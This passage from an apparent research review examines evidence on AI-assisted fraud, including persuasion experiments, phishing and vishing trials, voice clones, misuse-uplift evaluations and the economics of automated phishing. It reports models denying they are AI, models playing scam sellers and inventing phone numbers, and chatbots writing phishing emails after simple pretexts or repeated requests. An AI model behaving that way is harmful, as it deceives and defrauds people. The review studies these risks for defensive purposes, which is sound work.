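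Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers, so larger gifts probably account for most of the model's lead. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and could no longer detect an effect from either the canvassers or the model. This would matter little to a fraudster, because victims only need to stay convinced until they have paid.

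The experiment shows that a model can talk people into giving up money they could have kept, and it has a much stronger human baseline than the romance trial. But the money was a windfall of £1, the charity was real and well known, and the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. Someone considering sending their savings to an unfamiliar investment site has far more to lose and more reason to check.

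The way the model persuaded people may not suit fraud either. In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The models were more persuasive, but when the researchers held them to human length and speed, their lead over debaters who had trained against a model fell from 4.1 points on a 100-point scale to zero.

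A fraudster posing as a lonely engineer or a timber salesman can't send 300 words in a second without arousing suspicion. The model in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* wrote only 10 to 30 words at a time, with delays, so its lead must have had a cause other than speed, such as its constant attentiveness or the inexperience of the human partners. The debaters and canvassers also couldn't paste in prepared text, as workers in scam compounds routinely do. Still, the slowed-down models did as well as elite debaters, and a criminal who could never hire such people would gain a lot from software that equals them.

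Hackenburg and colleagues also found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. This would help a fraudster who invents an investment fund's past returns more than one who tries to deceive a bookkeeper like Dana, who knows what her own firm has ordered.

### Why content filters miss friendly messages

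A developer might try to detect such conversations in progress, or at least make its model disclose that it is an AI. In the romance trial, a single instruction not to reveal that it was an AI made the model pose as a human. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", putting each question to each model 20 times. The models kept up the human persona in all 300 answers.

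The researchers also tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective, three filters that developers can use to screen messages. Because sending real victims' chats to outside companies would have been unethical, they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues that imitated the early stages of the scam. Llama Guard flagged 2% of them, OpenAI's filter 18.8% and Perspective 1.6%. The researchers inspected the flags and found that all of them were mistakes. In one case, OpenAI's filter classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

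Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which used threats and urgent demands. The other two filters, designed to catch abuse rather than fraud, flagged none of them, so it is unsurprising that they also failed on the romance dialogues. Llama Guard's failure on the romance dialogues is more informative, but those dialogues ended before anyone asked for money, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag ordinary couples' conversations.

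All three filters judged one message at a time. The researchers recommend software that follows a whole conversation and looks for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. A company could also look across conversations for an account that is courting many people at once. The filter test didn't measure how well that would work, and it would be impossible if a criminal ran an open-weight model on their own machine.

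### Scam calls and cloned voices

A fraudster on the telephone can use either a language model or a voice clone without the other. For example, he can write a script himself and have a cloned voice read it.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested automated calls in which GPT-4 Turbo chose the words and a stock voice rather than a cloned one spoke them. The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at a fictional company and gave them invented information about it. Each person took three calls without knowing the callers were software. In one call, the system tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct telephone number.

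It succeeded with 124 people, or 52%. Of the 60 people told only to act professionally, 46 gave the information away, compared with 20 of the 60 who received the strongest warning, which mentioned earlier telephone scams against the company. The warnings probably helped, although the researchers recruited the groups one after another rather than assigning people to them at random.

These rates are a poor guide to real calls, because the secrets were invented and the participants' role included being helpful. The experiment also had no human callers, so it can't show uplift. A person with the same script might have done better, especially because the software tended to interrupt people who were spelling out a password. Of the 116 people who did not give the information, 48 deflected the request, for instance by asking for an email or suggesting a colleague.

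Studies of voice cloning usually keep the words fixed and change only the voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers from two short recordings each. They asked 304 listeners whether two clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. This result appears to be the source of the figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, a typical listener said yes 11% of the time.

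In other tests, listeners judge whether a voice is human. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared clones with generic AI voices, which don't imitate a particular person. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements through an online game that used 138 speech systems. The table shows how often listeners judged each kind of voice to be human.

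| Test | Listeners | AI voices | Judged AI voices human | Judged real voices human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Clones | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | Clones | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | Generic | 41% | 81% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Commercial systems | 39% | 64% |

Listeners had trouble spotting the cloned voices even though the researchers had asked them to look out for fakes. But they were judging strangers' voices, whereas a grandmother has known her grandson's voice for years. She may notice a poor copy that a stranger would accept, or she may be too frightened to listen closely.

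People also seem to be growing more suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong found that listeners recognised 64% of real recordings as real, compared with 73% in a similar test in 2021, while the share of fakes they identified hardly changed. The two tests used different recordings, which may explain part of the drop. If people are becoming more suspicious, that could protect them from scam calls, but a bookkeeper who rings a supplier to check might also doubt the genuine supplier's voice.

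In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had two people and two generic AI voices read the same 10- to 15-second openings from actual scam scripts. The 22 listeners correctly identified the speaker as human or AI only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. This seems to conflict with Lavan and colleagues' finding that generic voices are fairly easy to spot, but the scripts included "um" and "uh", which may have made the AI voices sound natural and the human readers stiff. With only two voices of each kind, the result may not apply to other voices. Bhatti and colleagues also did not test whether anyone would do what the caller asked.

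To separate the two contributions properly, researchers would need calls in which either a person or a model chooses the words, each with and without a cloned voice. None of these experiments included all four combinations. How much each part matters probably depends on the caller's story. If the caller claims to be from the victim's bank, the victim doesn't know the voice, so cloning adds little and the model's contribution is to replace a human caller. If the caller claims to be a grandson who needs bail, the cloned voice contributes more than the model, since the call may need only a few sentences, which the fraudster could write himself.

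### Scams between two models

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models try to scam one another in English and Chinese. The resulting 18,648 dialogues covered ten types of fraud and ran for at most ten turns each. Human annotators checked the outcomes.

The attacker succeeded in 4.1% of the dialogues in one language and 5.4% in the other. The simulated victim explicitly identified the scam in about a third of all dialogues, and a similar share ended without a clear result. Most of the rest, roughly a quarter of the total, broke down because a model's safeguards intervened.

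The success rate of about 5% may not hold for real victims, who differ from the simulated ones. The simulated victims' instructions described an ordinary user in a potentially suspicious situation and encouraged them to ask questions, a hint that real victims don't get. A model also has no savings to lose, no loneliness to relieve and no manager waiting for a payment. The attackers had only ten turns, whereas a romance scammer has weeks. Some of these differences probably make a model harder to deceive than a person, but others may make it easier, since a model loses nothing by handing over a placeholder instead of a real security code.

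The number of dialogues does not solve this problem, though it allows a precise measurement of how these eight models interact. The results varied considerably with the model that played the victim. Yuan and colleagues also left out OpenAI's GPT models, which consistently refused to play the scammer from the first turn, so the success rate describes only models that would play the scammer. The researchers warn against reading that rate as an estimate of how well scams work in the real world.

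Simulations are more useful for finding tactics worth testing on people. The simulated victims often defended themselves by asking for verification, delaying or insisting on another channel, much like the 48 people who put off the automated caller in the experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues. The similarity is encouraging but loose. A stronger check would be to test the same scam scripts on volunteers and simulated victims to see whether the scripts that deceive more of the models also deceive more of the people.

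## How much help do models give someone planning a fraud?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers designed the fraud before the model wrote or said anything. A real offender has to design it himself, so he might ask a model for a plan, a way to find victims or advice on avoiding detection, as well as for an email. The AI Security Institute tested 14 models on all these kinds of request and concluded that they offer "relatively minimal uplift". This is one of the more reassuring findings about AI and fraud, but it is due in large part to how often the models refused.

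### Twelve requests for each crime

In the institute's study, Mai and colleagues chose three crimes: romance scams, identity theft and CEO scams, the kind of business email compromise in which the offender poses as an executive. For each crime, they wrote separate requests for their three kinds of offender, which made nine scenarios.

Each run consisted of twelve requests, two for each stage from planning to scaling. The second request in each pair was for more detail. The researchers fixed the wording in advance, so the requests did not depend on the model's replies. They tested several models at more than one setting for how long the model reasons before answering. They ran each of the 20,088 combinations of request, model and settings five times.

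OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded the replies on two six-level scales, which the researchers had developed with police and policy specialists. One scale measures whether a reply contains material an offender could use. The other measures how much the reply adds to what they could find on the web.

| Level | Usable material | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no reply | Refusal or no reply |
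| 2 | General information only | About what a basic web search gives |
| 3 | A tailored draft that needs more work | Better organised than the results of manual research |
| 4 | Material ready to use immediately | Detailed instructions, including how to solve problems |
| 5 | A tool that does the task under supervision | New insights and details that are hard to find |
| 6 | A tool that needs hardly any supervision | Predictions of future developments |

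For someone posing as a chief executive by email, a level 2 reply on the first scale might explain in general terms why such emails work, while a level 4 reply would be an email ready to send. On the second scale, a level 2 reply gives roughly what a few searches would find, and a level 4 reply gives guidance that, according to the researchers, people typically find only in specialised communities.

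On usable material, 88.5% of the replies scored 2 or below and 5.6% scored 4 or above. On information, 67.5% scored 2 or below and 7.5% scored 4 or above.

The choice of model affected the scores for usable material more than anything else. The two uncensored models reached level 4 or above on that scale in 22.5% of their replies. One of them, for example, supplied backstories for fake dating profiles. CEO scams drew the most help, followed by romance scams and then identity theft. This makes sense because an executive's request for a payment looks like ordinary business writing, whereas some of the identity theft requests involved breaking into computer systems. Innocent-sounding requests drew more help than openly criminal ones. The offender's technical skill made very little difference.

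Most of the replies with ready-to-use material came from models that the study does not class as uncensored, although UK AISI's own summary attributes the high scores almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The two uncensored models produced only about one in sixteen of all replies, so they can account for at most about a quarter of those with ready-to-use material. One of the other models, Mistral Medium, had the highest predicted score for information when the requests sounded innocent. An offender who can find an ordinary model with weak safeguards may therefore not need an altered one.

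### Ability and willingness

A low score can reflect a model's low ability or its low willingness to help. Ability is how good the model's work is when it cooperates, and willingness is how often it cooperates. The institute's scales combine the two, because a refusal scores 1 however good the work would have been. Suppose a model refuses nine requests for a fake invoice and produces a perfect one, at level 4, on the tenth. Its average score is 1.3, close to the 1 that a model would get by always refusing, even though the fraudster got the invoice he needed.

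How often a model complies with requests to help with fraud can change greatly while its ability to help stays the same. In *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) sent six inexpensive models 160 requests for material for frauds common in Nigeria, such as fake bank alerts and job offers. They then repeated the test with a general safety instruction like one a company might add to a model before offering it to customers.

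| Model | Harmful replies, no instruction | Harmful replies, safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 99.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 55.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.3% | 18.8% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 21.3% | 0.0% |

A single person graded all the replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but grading errors can't explain a drop from 99% to 3%. The instruction didn't change Mistral Small's ability to write a scam. It protects the public only where someone other than the fraudster controls it, as in a bank's customer service chatbot. A fraudster who rents direct access to the model or runs his own copy can leave it out.

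The institute's uncensored models come closest to showing ability without refusals, but both were small, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Their scores show how much a fairly weak model helps when it usually cooperates. Several of the strongest models mostly refused, so the study reveals little about how much they could have helped. UK AISI concludes that safety training, "not capability level", determines the risk of misuse. That fairly describes the models as released, but the study does not show that a much more capable model would be equally harmless without its safeguards.

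### How far to trust "minimal"

The institute's conclusion fits the scores for usable material better than the scores for information. Almost a third of the replies scored 3 or above on information, which means they were at least better organised than what an offender would get from manual research. That comparison is uncertain, because it relied on experts' estimates of what a search would find. A police fraud specialist knows which words to search for and which results to trust. If a beginner would find less, the scores understate how much the models help beginners.

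The grading adds further uncertainty. On usable material, GPT-4.1's agreement with the human experts was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 between the experts themselves. On information, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This level of agreement is good enough to separate helpful models from unhelpful ones. But only 5.6% of replies reached level 4 on usable material, so a modest number of grading mistakes could change that share considerably. The reported margin of error, from 5.5% to 5.8%, is narrow because it reflects the large number of replies and leaves out grading mistakes.

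Mai and colleagues tried only basic ways to get around the safeguards and expect more skilled attempts to get more help. They also found that the same model could refuse a request in one run and answer it in another. An offender can ask again after a refusal, but each refusal still lowers the model's average score for helpfulness.

The newest model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the study can't show how the models of late 2026 would respond. Newer models are not necessarily more helpful to criminals, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest predicted scores.

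### Why a low score and a successful email are compatible

The institute's results need not conflict with those of the phishing experiments, in one of which more than half of the volunteers clicked on emails that a model had written. The phishing researchers needed only one kind of document, from a model willing to write it, and they could improve their instructions before sending anything. The institute averaged the scores for twelve fixed requests across a whole crime, and some of these, such as the ones about planning, may call for advice more than for a finished document.

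The institute's scales also don't measure whether a text would deceive anyone. A short note about new bank details adds no information beyond what a web search could supply, yet a bookkeeper like Dana might believe it. The highest levels are for new insights and for tools that work almost unaided. But a fraudster who needs one believable email can get it from a level 4 reply, or from a level 3 draft that he corrects himself.

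### Six chatbots and 108 older volunteers

For the September 2025 special report *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Reuters journalists asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the criminal purpose clear, but all six wrote such emails after a little persistence or a simple pretext. Their refusals were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later when a reporter made the same request in a new chat.

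The reporters generated several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. Fred Heiding, who had led the study with 101 volunteers, tested them on 108 members of a retirement community and a computer club in California, all of whom had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each person received between one and three of the emails. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 people, or 11%, clicked a link. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 6% to 18%.

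Reuters compares the 11% with a 5.8% success rate from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent their own employees millions of test scam emails in a year. But the 11% is a share of people, many of whom got more than one email, while Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails. The chatbots' 268 emails led to 12 clicks, a rate of 4.5%, which is slightly below Proofpoint's average. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the chatbots wrote unusually good emails. It doesn't show that they wrote poor ones either, because retired volunteers and office workers differ too much.

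None of the volunteers received an email written by a person for comparison, so the exercise can't show whether the chatbots gave the reporters any uplift. It does show that someone with ordinary access to popular chatbots could obtain emails containing links that some older people would click. Heiding and Lermen describe those who clicked as "compromised", but the link led to an explanation of the study, so nobody had the chance to enter a password or send money.

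The numbers are also too small to rank the chatbots. Meta AI's emails drew 8 clicks from 91 messages and ChatGPT's drew none from 33, but no clicks in 33 messages is consistent with a true click rate of up to about 10%. The emails differed in topic too, from a charity to a discount programme. Reuters warns that the results do not measure the chatbots' relative power to deceive.

Heiding and Lermen separately tested whether models would comply, sending 40 requests to each of six models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of the four categories. Heiding and Lermen asked only for scam messages, counted any such message as a failure of the safeguards even if it came with a warning, and did not grade how useful it was. Their result is therefore not directly comparable with the institute's, though it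 looks much worse.

### Copying a website

Many phishing emails lead to a fake login page, and making a convincing copy of a real one used to require some programming. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, tested whether models can do this for people who can't program. They gave 40 coding agents (models that can create files and run programs) a picture of a website and asked for a copy. Each agent got five versions of the request, with an innocent explanation of its purpose.

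The researchers list results for 37 of the agents. Their percentages work out to 82 of 185 attempts in which the code ran without repairs. They name two models that refused, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3, but say elsewhere in the paper that none did. Most of the other failures were technical. Meta's Llama models, for example, never produced a working site and mostly described how to build one. In this test, unlike the institute's, a low score usually reflected a lack of ability. The researchers note that many of the failed sites needed only small repairs, which a programmer could have made but a beginner might not.

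Code that runs can still produce a poor copy. The researchers compared screenshots of the copies with the original, pixel by pixel, and scaled the scores so that the closest match got 100% and the worst got 0%. GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex scored between 92% and 100%, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 54%, and no other model scored above 31%. This measure is quick but crude. If a copy shifts the whole page down slightly, many pixels no longer match, but a visitor might not notice. A small mistake in the company's name would hardly affect the score but could give the fraud away.

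The sites ran only on the researchers' own computers, and no potential victims saw them. Malloy and Tegawende also did not ask anyone to copy the site without a model. The small trial by Mishra and Varshney included that comparison, and students with a model were far more likely to finish a phishing page than those without one.

### Newer models in a marketplace scam

In a test from November 2026, Squire (2026, *I Do Intend to Deliver*) had ten then-current models play a seller who offers free patio furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. The same model played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from trusting to guarded. Each model had 120 conversations.

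Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying in advance. Eight of the ten models played the seller almost every time. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Meta's Muse Spark often stopped to warn the buyer. Only the guarded buyers, who wanted proof that the seller was a real, traceable person, usually kept their money. Some sellers invented that proof. Moonshot's Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 conversations with guarded buyers and got paid in all 16.

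Squire concludes that "Capability is not the constraint; willingness is". The evidence for willingness is stronger than the evidence for capability, because the simulated buyers were easy to persuade. Their instructions told them to want the furniture and to accept a delivery fee, and three of the four characters needed little persuasion. The instructions also told the buyers that they were in a simulation. Squire warns against treating the payment rates as comparable to those of real people.

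Whether the models were willing to commit fraud is also debatable. The seller's instructions didn't call the arrangement a scam or state that the furniture didn't exist. In 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the seller had recognised a possible scam and continued anyway. One such model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reasoned that it did "intend to deliver". Squire treats this as an invented excuse, but nothing in the instructions contradicted it, and an honest person giving away furniture might also charge for delivery. The invented phone numbers are clearer evidence of willingness to deceive, because the models had no number to give. A fraudster gets the help he wants even if the model doesn't know that there is no furniture.

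The results also show why counting refusals isn't enough to judge safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only 7 of its 120 conversations, but in 88 others it agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, so the buyer lost nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never refused, and made the same concession in 29 conversations, all with guarded buyers. Buyers paid in advance in 25 of Opus's conversations and 90 of GPT's, even though the two models would score about equally on refusals.

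A model's willingness to help also seems to depend heavily on the task and the model's version. In the 2025 tests by Heiding and Lermen, Grok was among the models that readily wrote scam messages, while Claude and GPT were the most reluctant. In Squire's test, Grok was the only model that always refused, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro played the seller every time. The two tests differ too much to show how much any company's safeguards improved or worsened. But a model's refusal to write a phishing email is weak evidence that its successor will refuse to take part in a scam conversation.

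### Tests by the developers

Model developers have tested whether their models can help with fraud since at least 2023. According to Reuters, OpenAI reported in March of that year that GPT-4 was useful for drafting phishing emails, and that one tester had used it to write targeted emails to a company's employees. OpenAI said it had trained its models to refuse malicious requests of this kind.

Some later tests measure persuasion. Squire describes OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model that has supposedly just received $100. The score is how often the second model pays and how much. Google DeepMind's Money Talks also tests persuasion with money, and Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* tests spear phishing on simulated victims.

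Other tests measure whether models are willing to help. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model it released in September 2026, states that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when someone asks it to carry out tasks that would help them commit fraud. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that protect the public product and chose difficult cases, so the failure rates are not estimates of what happens in everyday use. The score is the share of cases in which the model's answers and actions comply with OpenAI's policies. It doesn't measure how successful a fraud would be if the model did help.

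A developer can measure ability separately by testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes such a test for influence campaigns, which are large-scale attempts to manipulate opinion. The helpful-only model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared to have become so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models. The system card lists no separate test for fraud or phishing. The influence test is a limited substitute, because a model that can spread a message to thousands of people may fail to persuade one cautious bookkeeper to change a supplier's bank details.

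## How does automation change the attacker's costs and returns?

Tests of ability and willingness leave out price. A fraudster who can already write a convincing email may still gain a lot from a model that writes one for three cents. His expected profit from each person he targets is

profit per target = p × V − c

where p is the click rate, V is the value of a click and c is the cost of reaching one person. The value of a click is the chance that it leads to a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss. If one click in 100 ends in a $200 theft, a click is worth $2.

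### What a click costs

Most of the numbers come from an experiment by Czybik and colleagues. Their program needed about 50 hours on one graphics card to research 4,010 people and write each of them an email. Renting the card cost an estimated $100 and the searches $20, or $0.03 per email. Their human expert took seven minutes per email, so writing all 4,010 would have taken about 470 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each of the expert's emails cost $2.33.

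| | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $0.03 | $2.33 |
| Click rate among forewarned university staff | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Cost per click | $0.30 | $9.60 |
| Profit per target if a click is worth $2 | $0.17 | −$1.85 |
| Profit per target if a click is worth $300 | $29.97 | $70.27 |

For each target, writing by hand costs $2.30 more and brings 0.142 more clicks, so it pays better only when a click is worth more than about $16 ($2.30 ÷ 0.142).

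Mass fraud usually falls below that line. A fraudster who steals $200 from one in 100 people who click loses money on handwritten emails and makes an average of 17 cents on each automated one. Business email compromise can be far above the line. If one click in 200 leads to a diverted payment of $60,000, each click is worth an average of $300, and a fraudster with a list of forty building firms can expect to make about $1,600 more by writing the emails himself than by automating them, for less than five hours' work. The click rate is only a stand-in here, because such emails often ask for a reply or a payment and contain no link.

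The $16 line also assumes that targets are scarce. For the cost of one handwritten email, a fraudster could send 78 automated ones and get about eight clicks, compared with a quarter of a click from the handwritten email. With an endless supply of equally good targets, he would therefore do better to automate, however much a click is worth. But few firms pay $60,000 invoices by email to a supplier whose mailbox he has already broken into, so he has reason to write to those firms by hand.

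### Changing the assumptions

The break-even value depends heavily on some of these figures and hardly at all on others.

| Change to the example | Writing by hand pays better above |
|---|---|
| None | $16 |
| Wage of $2.25 an hour | $1.60 |
| Wage of $34.55 an hour | $28 |
| 34 minutes per handwritten email | $80 |
| Automated click rate of 20% | $55 |
| A person checks each automated email for one minute | $14 |

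The two wages are the global and American averages that Heiding and colleagues use in their model. The 34 minutes is roughly how long they took per person to research and write to four people by hand. The low wage matters most for organised gangs, such as those whose insiders said forced labour was cheaper than running the models.

Cheaper computing would barely change the break-even value. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the cost of generating an email, without the web research, at $0.002 to $0.004, but a tenfold saving on three cents moves the break-even value by only about 20 cents. Better writing would matter much more, because if a model matched the expert's 24.2% click rate, writing by hand would never pay. The expert's rate is based on 99 delivered emails, and the uncertainty from that small sample alone is consistent with a break-even value anywhere from about $10 to $33.

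The three cents exclude the cost of checking the emails. Czybik and colleagues read every email before sending it and removed four for inappropriate content. A fraudster might skip that step, but a minute spent reading each email, at $20 an hour, would raise the cost per click from $0.30 to $3.60.

For low-value scams, the alternative to an automated personalised email is a generic one, which costs almost nothing per recipient. Among comparable recipients in Braunschweig, personalised emails brought about 3.6 more clicks per hundred than the model's generic email, for an extra $3. At those figures, personalisation is profitable if a click is worth more than about 80 cents. Automated personalisation would then suit the wide range of frauds between bulk scams that earn pennies per click and those valuable enough to justify a person's time.

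### Where "up to 50 times" comes from

Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They use almost the same formula, but they calculate profit per hour of the fraudster's time:

profit per hour = (p × V − C) ÷ t − w

Here t is the hours spent per target, w is the hourly wage the attacker could earn elsewhere, and C is the cost of computing and web domains. The paper values a successful theft at $136, an industry estimate. Nobody has published a credible figure for how often a click leads to a theft, so the paper uses the rates at which visitors to commercial websites become customers: 0.6% in the worst industry, 2.35% at the median and 7.9% in the best. A click is then worth $0.82, $3.20 or $10.74. The table shows the results at the global average wage.

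| | Human expert | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Time per target | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Profit per hour, worst rate | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| Profit per hour, median rate | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| Profit per hour, best rate | $9.40 | $341.90 |

The paper does not show how it derived the figure of 50. Its table implies a ratio of about 82 at the median rate and 36 at the best one. The expert loses money at the worst rate, and at every rate if he is paid American wages, so no ratio exists in those cases. The click rates are practically equal, so nearly all of automation's advantage comes from assuming that the expert needs thirty times as long.

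Contrary to that assumption, the experts in the experiment wrote one email for all 24 recipients, so half an hour of work comes to 75 seconds per person. The expert would then earn about $80 an hour at the median rate, compared with $98 for the automated system. A larger, more varied group would need tailored emails, but an expert who writes those might also get more clicks than the automated system, as the expert in Braunschweig did.

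The 50-fold gain is also a gain per hour, so the fraudster gets it only if he spends the hours he saves on more targets. On a fixed list of targets at the median rate, automation earns $1.63 per person and the expert $0.60, a ratio of 2.7. Those figures exclude the cost of building the system, which the researchers estimate at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. To recover that sum, the fraudster needs 2,832 targets at the best rate, 9,878 at the median and 45,860 at the worst. The paper states that automation overtakes the human expert at around 5,000 targets, but its figures put that point between 15,000 and 16,000. Building such a tool with current coding agents would probably cost much less. At a tenth of the cost, automation would overtake the expert at about 1,600 targets.

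Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and that this probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is. If every click took the fraudster ten minutes of follow-up, the automated system's profit at the median rate would fall from $98 an hour to about $13.

### Why cheaper deception need not bring proportionally more fraud

To earn $98 an hour for a forty-hour week, the fraudster has to write to 2,400 new people, handle about 1,290 clicks and collect from 30 victims. By the estimate Heiding and colleagues use, filters tend to block a domain after about 100 emails, so he also needs 24 new domains a week, at about a dollar each. Accounts that can receive stolen money are harder to replace, and he has to reveal one to every victim he asks for money.

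*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) studied a system that exploits this weakness. Over five months, a ChatGPT-based program wrote to 2,638 known scam addresses as a fictional victim, while human operators reviewed and sometimes edited its messages. Scammers answered in 48.7% of cases, and the researchers report that about 32% disclosed details such as mule accounts, which the operators passed to banks and the authorities. The exchanges that developed averaged 13 messages. Fake victims therefore hurt fraudsters by exposing their accounts and wasting their time.

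One counterargument is that an account limits the number of payments more than their size. A fraudster short of accounts can use a model to find richer victims or recruit more mules. One account can also serve several frauds. For example, the same account received money from both the Missouri pensioner and the Oregon city. Siadati and colleagues did not measure how scarce such accounts are or whether reporting them reduced losses, so it is uncertain how much the supply of accounts limits fraud.

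Filters are another obstacle, because a campaign large enough to exploit cheap emails leaves patterns. The Braunschweig university's filter flagged almost none of the test emails, but Czybik and colleagues note that it could have caught them by the recurring sender names. Fraudsters also adapt. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.9 million phishing emails reported between June 2025 and June 2026. Many of the fake invoices had moved into PDF attachments, leaving little for a filter that reads only the message text to examine. Among the actions that invoice scams requested, the share involving contact outside email and the web, such as a phone call, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. The 2015 emails come from a separate historical collection, which may account for part of the change. Phone calls also add to the fraudster's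 costs, since someone must answer them unless an automated voice can.

Recipients may also grow wary as deceptive messages multiply. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits may last only until people adapt. At the Braunschweig university, the fake password reset drew fewer clicks than similar emails had the year before, although Czybik and colleagues note that holidays and inactive accounts could explain the drop. Anti-phishing training has a mixed record, and *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites a study of 12,511 employees in which it did not significantly reduce clicks.

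Even if recipients did become wary, automated fraudsters would be the last to be deterred. If a click is worth $3.20 and an automated email costs three cents, the fraudster makes a profit until the click rate falls below 1%. Someone paying $20 an hour for handwritten emails would need a click rate of 73% to break even. A modest fall in trust could therefore make manual mass phishing unprofitable while automated phishing remained profitable. All three obstacles make it unlikely that cutting the cost of an email a hundredfold would increase theft a hundredfold, but they don't rule out a substantial rise.

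### Models as filters

Defenders can use the same models to detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how suspicious 381 emails were, and it flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails with no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. The phishing sample was also unrepresentative, because the researchers' own tool wrote 301 of the 363 phishing emails. All ten that Claude missed were among the 53 everyday phishing emails from public databases, so it caught 81% of that group. GPT-4o, given the same task, flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment with human participants.

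False alarms matter so much because most mail is genuine. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured them on 3,911 legitimate emails and describes a firm that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. Based on its test results, Claude Sonnet 4 with an ordinary threshold would catch about 470 phishing emails a day and flag about 1,980 genuine ones. The researchers then set a stricter threshold by comparing each email's score with those of 2,000 emails known to be genuine. That would cut false alarms to about 400 a day but miss about 30 more phishing emails. Most of the unwanted mail in their test was ordinary spam, so the detection rate for phishing alone may differ.

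Litvak tested 11 models as phishing filters on 2,000 synthetic emails and found that the instructions could matter more than the model. GPT-4o mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when told to put security first and 97% when told to be efficient. The best instructions relied on comparing the sender's domain with the link's, and detection fell by up to half when the attacker registered one domain for both.

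Scams outside email appear harder to classify. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,742 texts collected from Reddit, image searches and paid contributors. The models had to label each text as a scam, clean or uncertain. The best models agreed with the human labels about 65% of the time, whereas calling everything a scam would have scored 47%. The task was hard by design, since annotators had marked 802 texts as uncertain and many came from people asking strangers whether a message was genuine. The models were also older.

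*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) gave four systems only a summary of each email, with details such as the subject line and the number of spelling errors. The most accurate system, a decision model called Jev, cost less than two cents per 1,000 emails.

| Test | System | Harmful messages caught | Genuine messages not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
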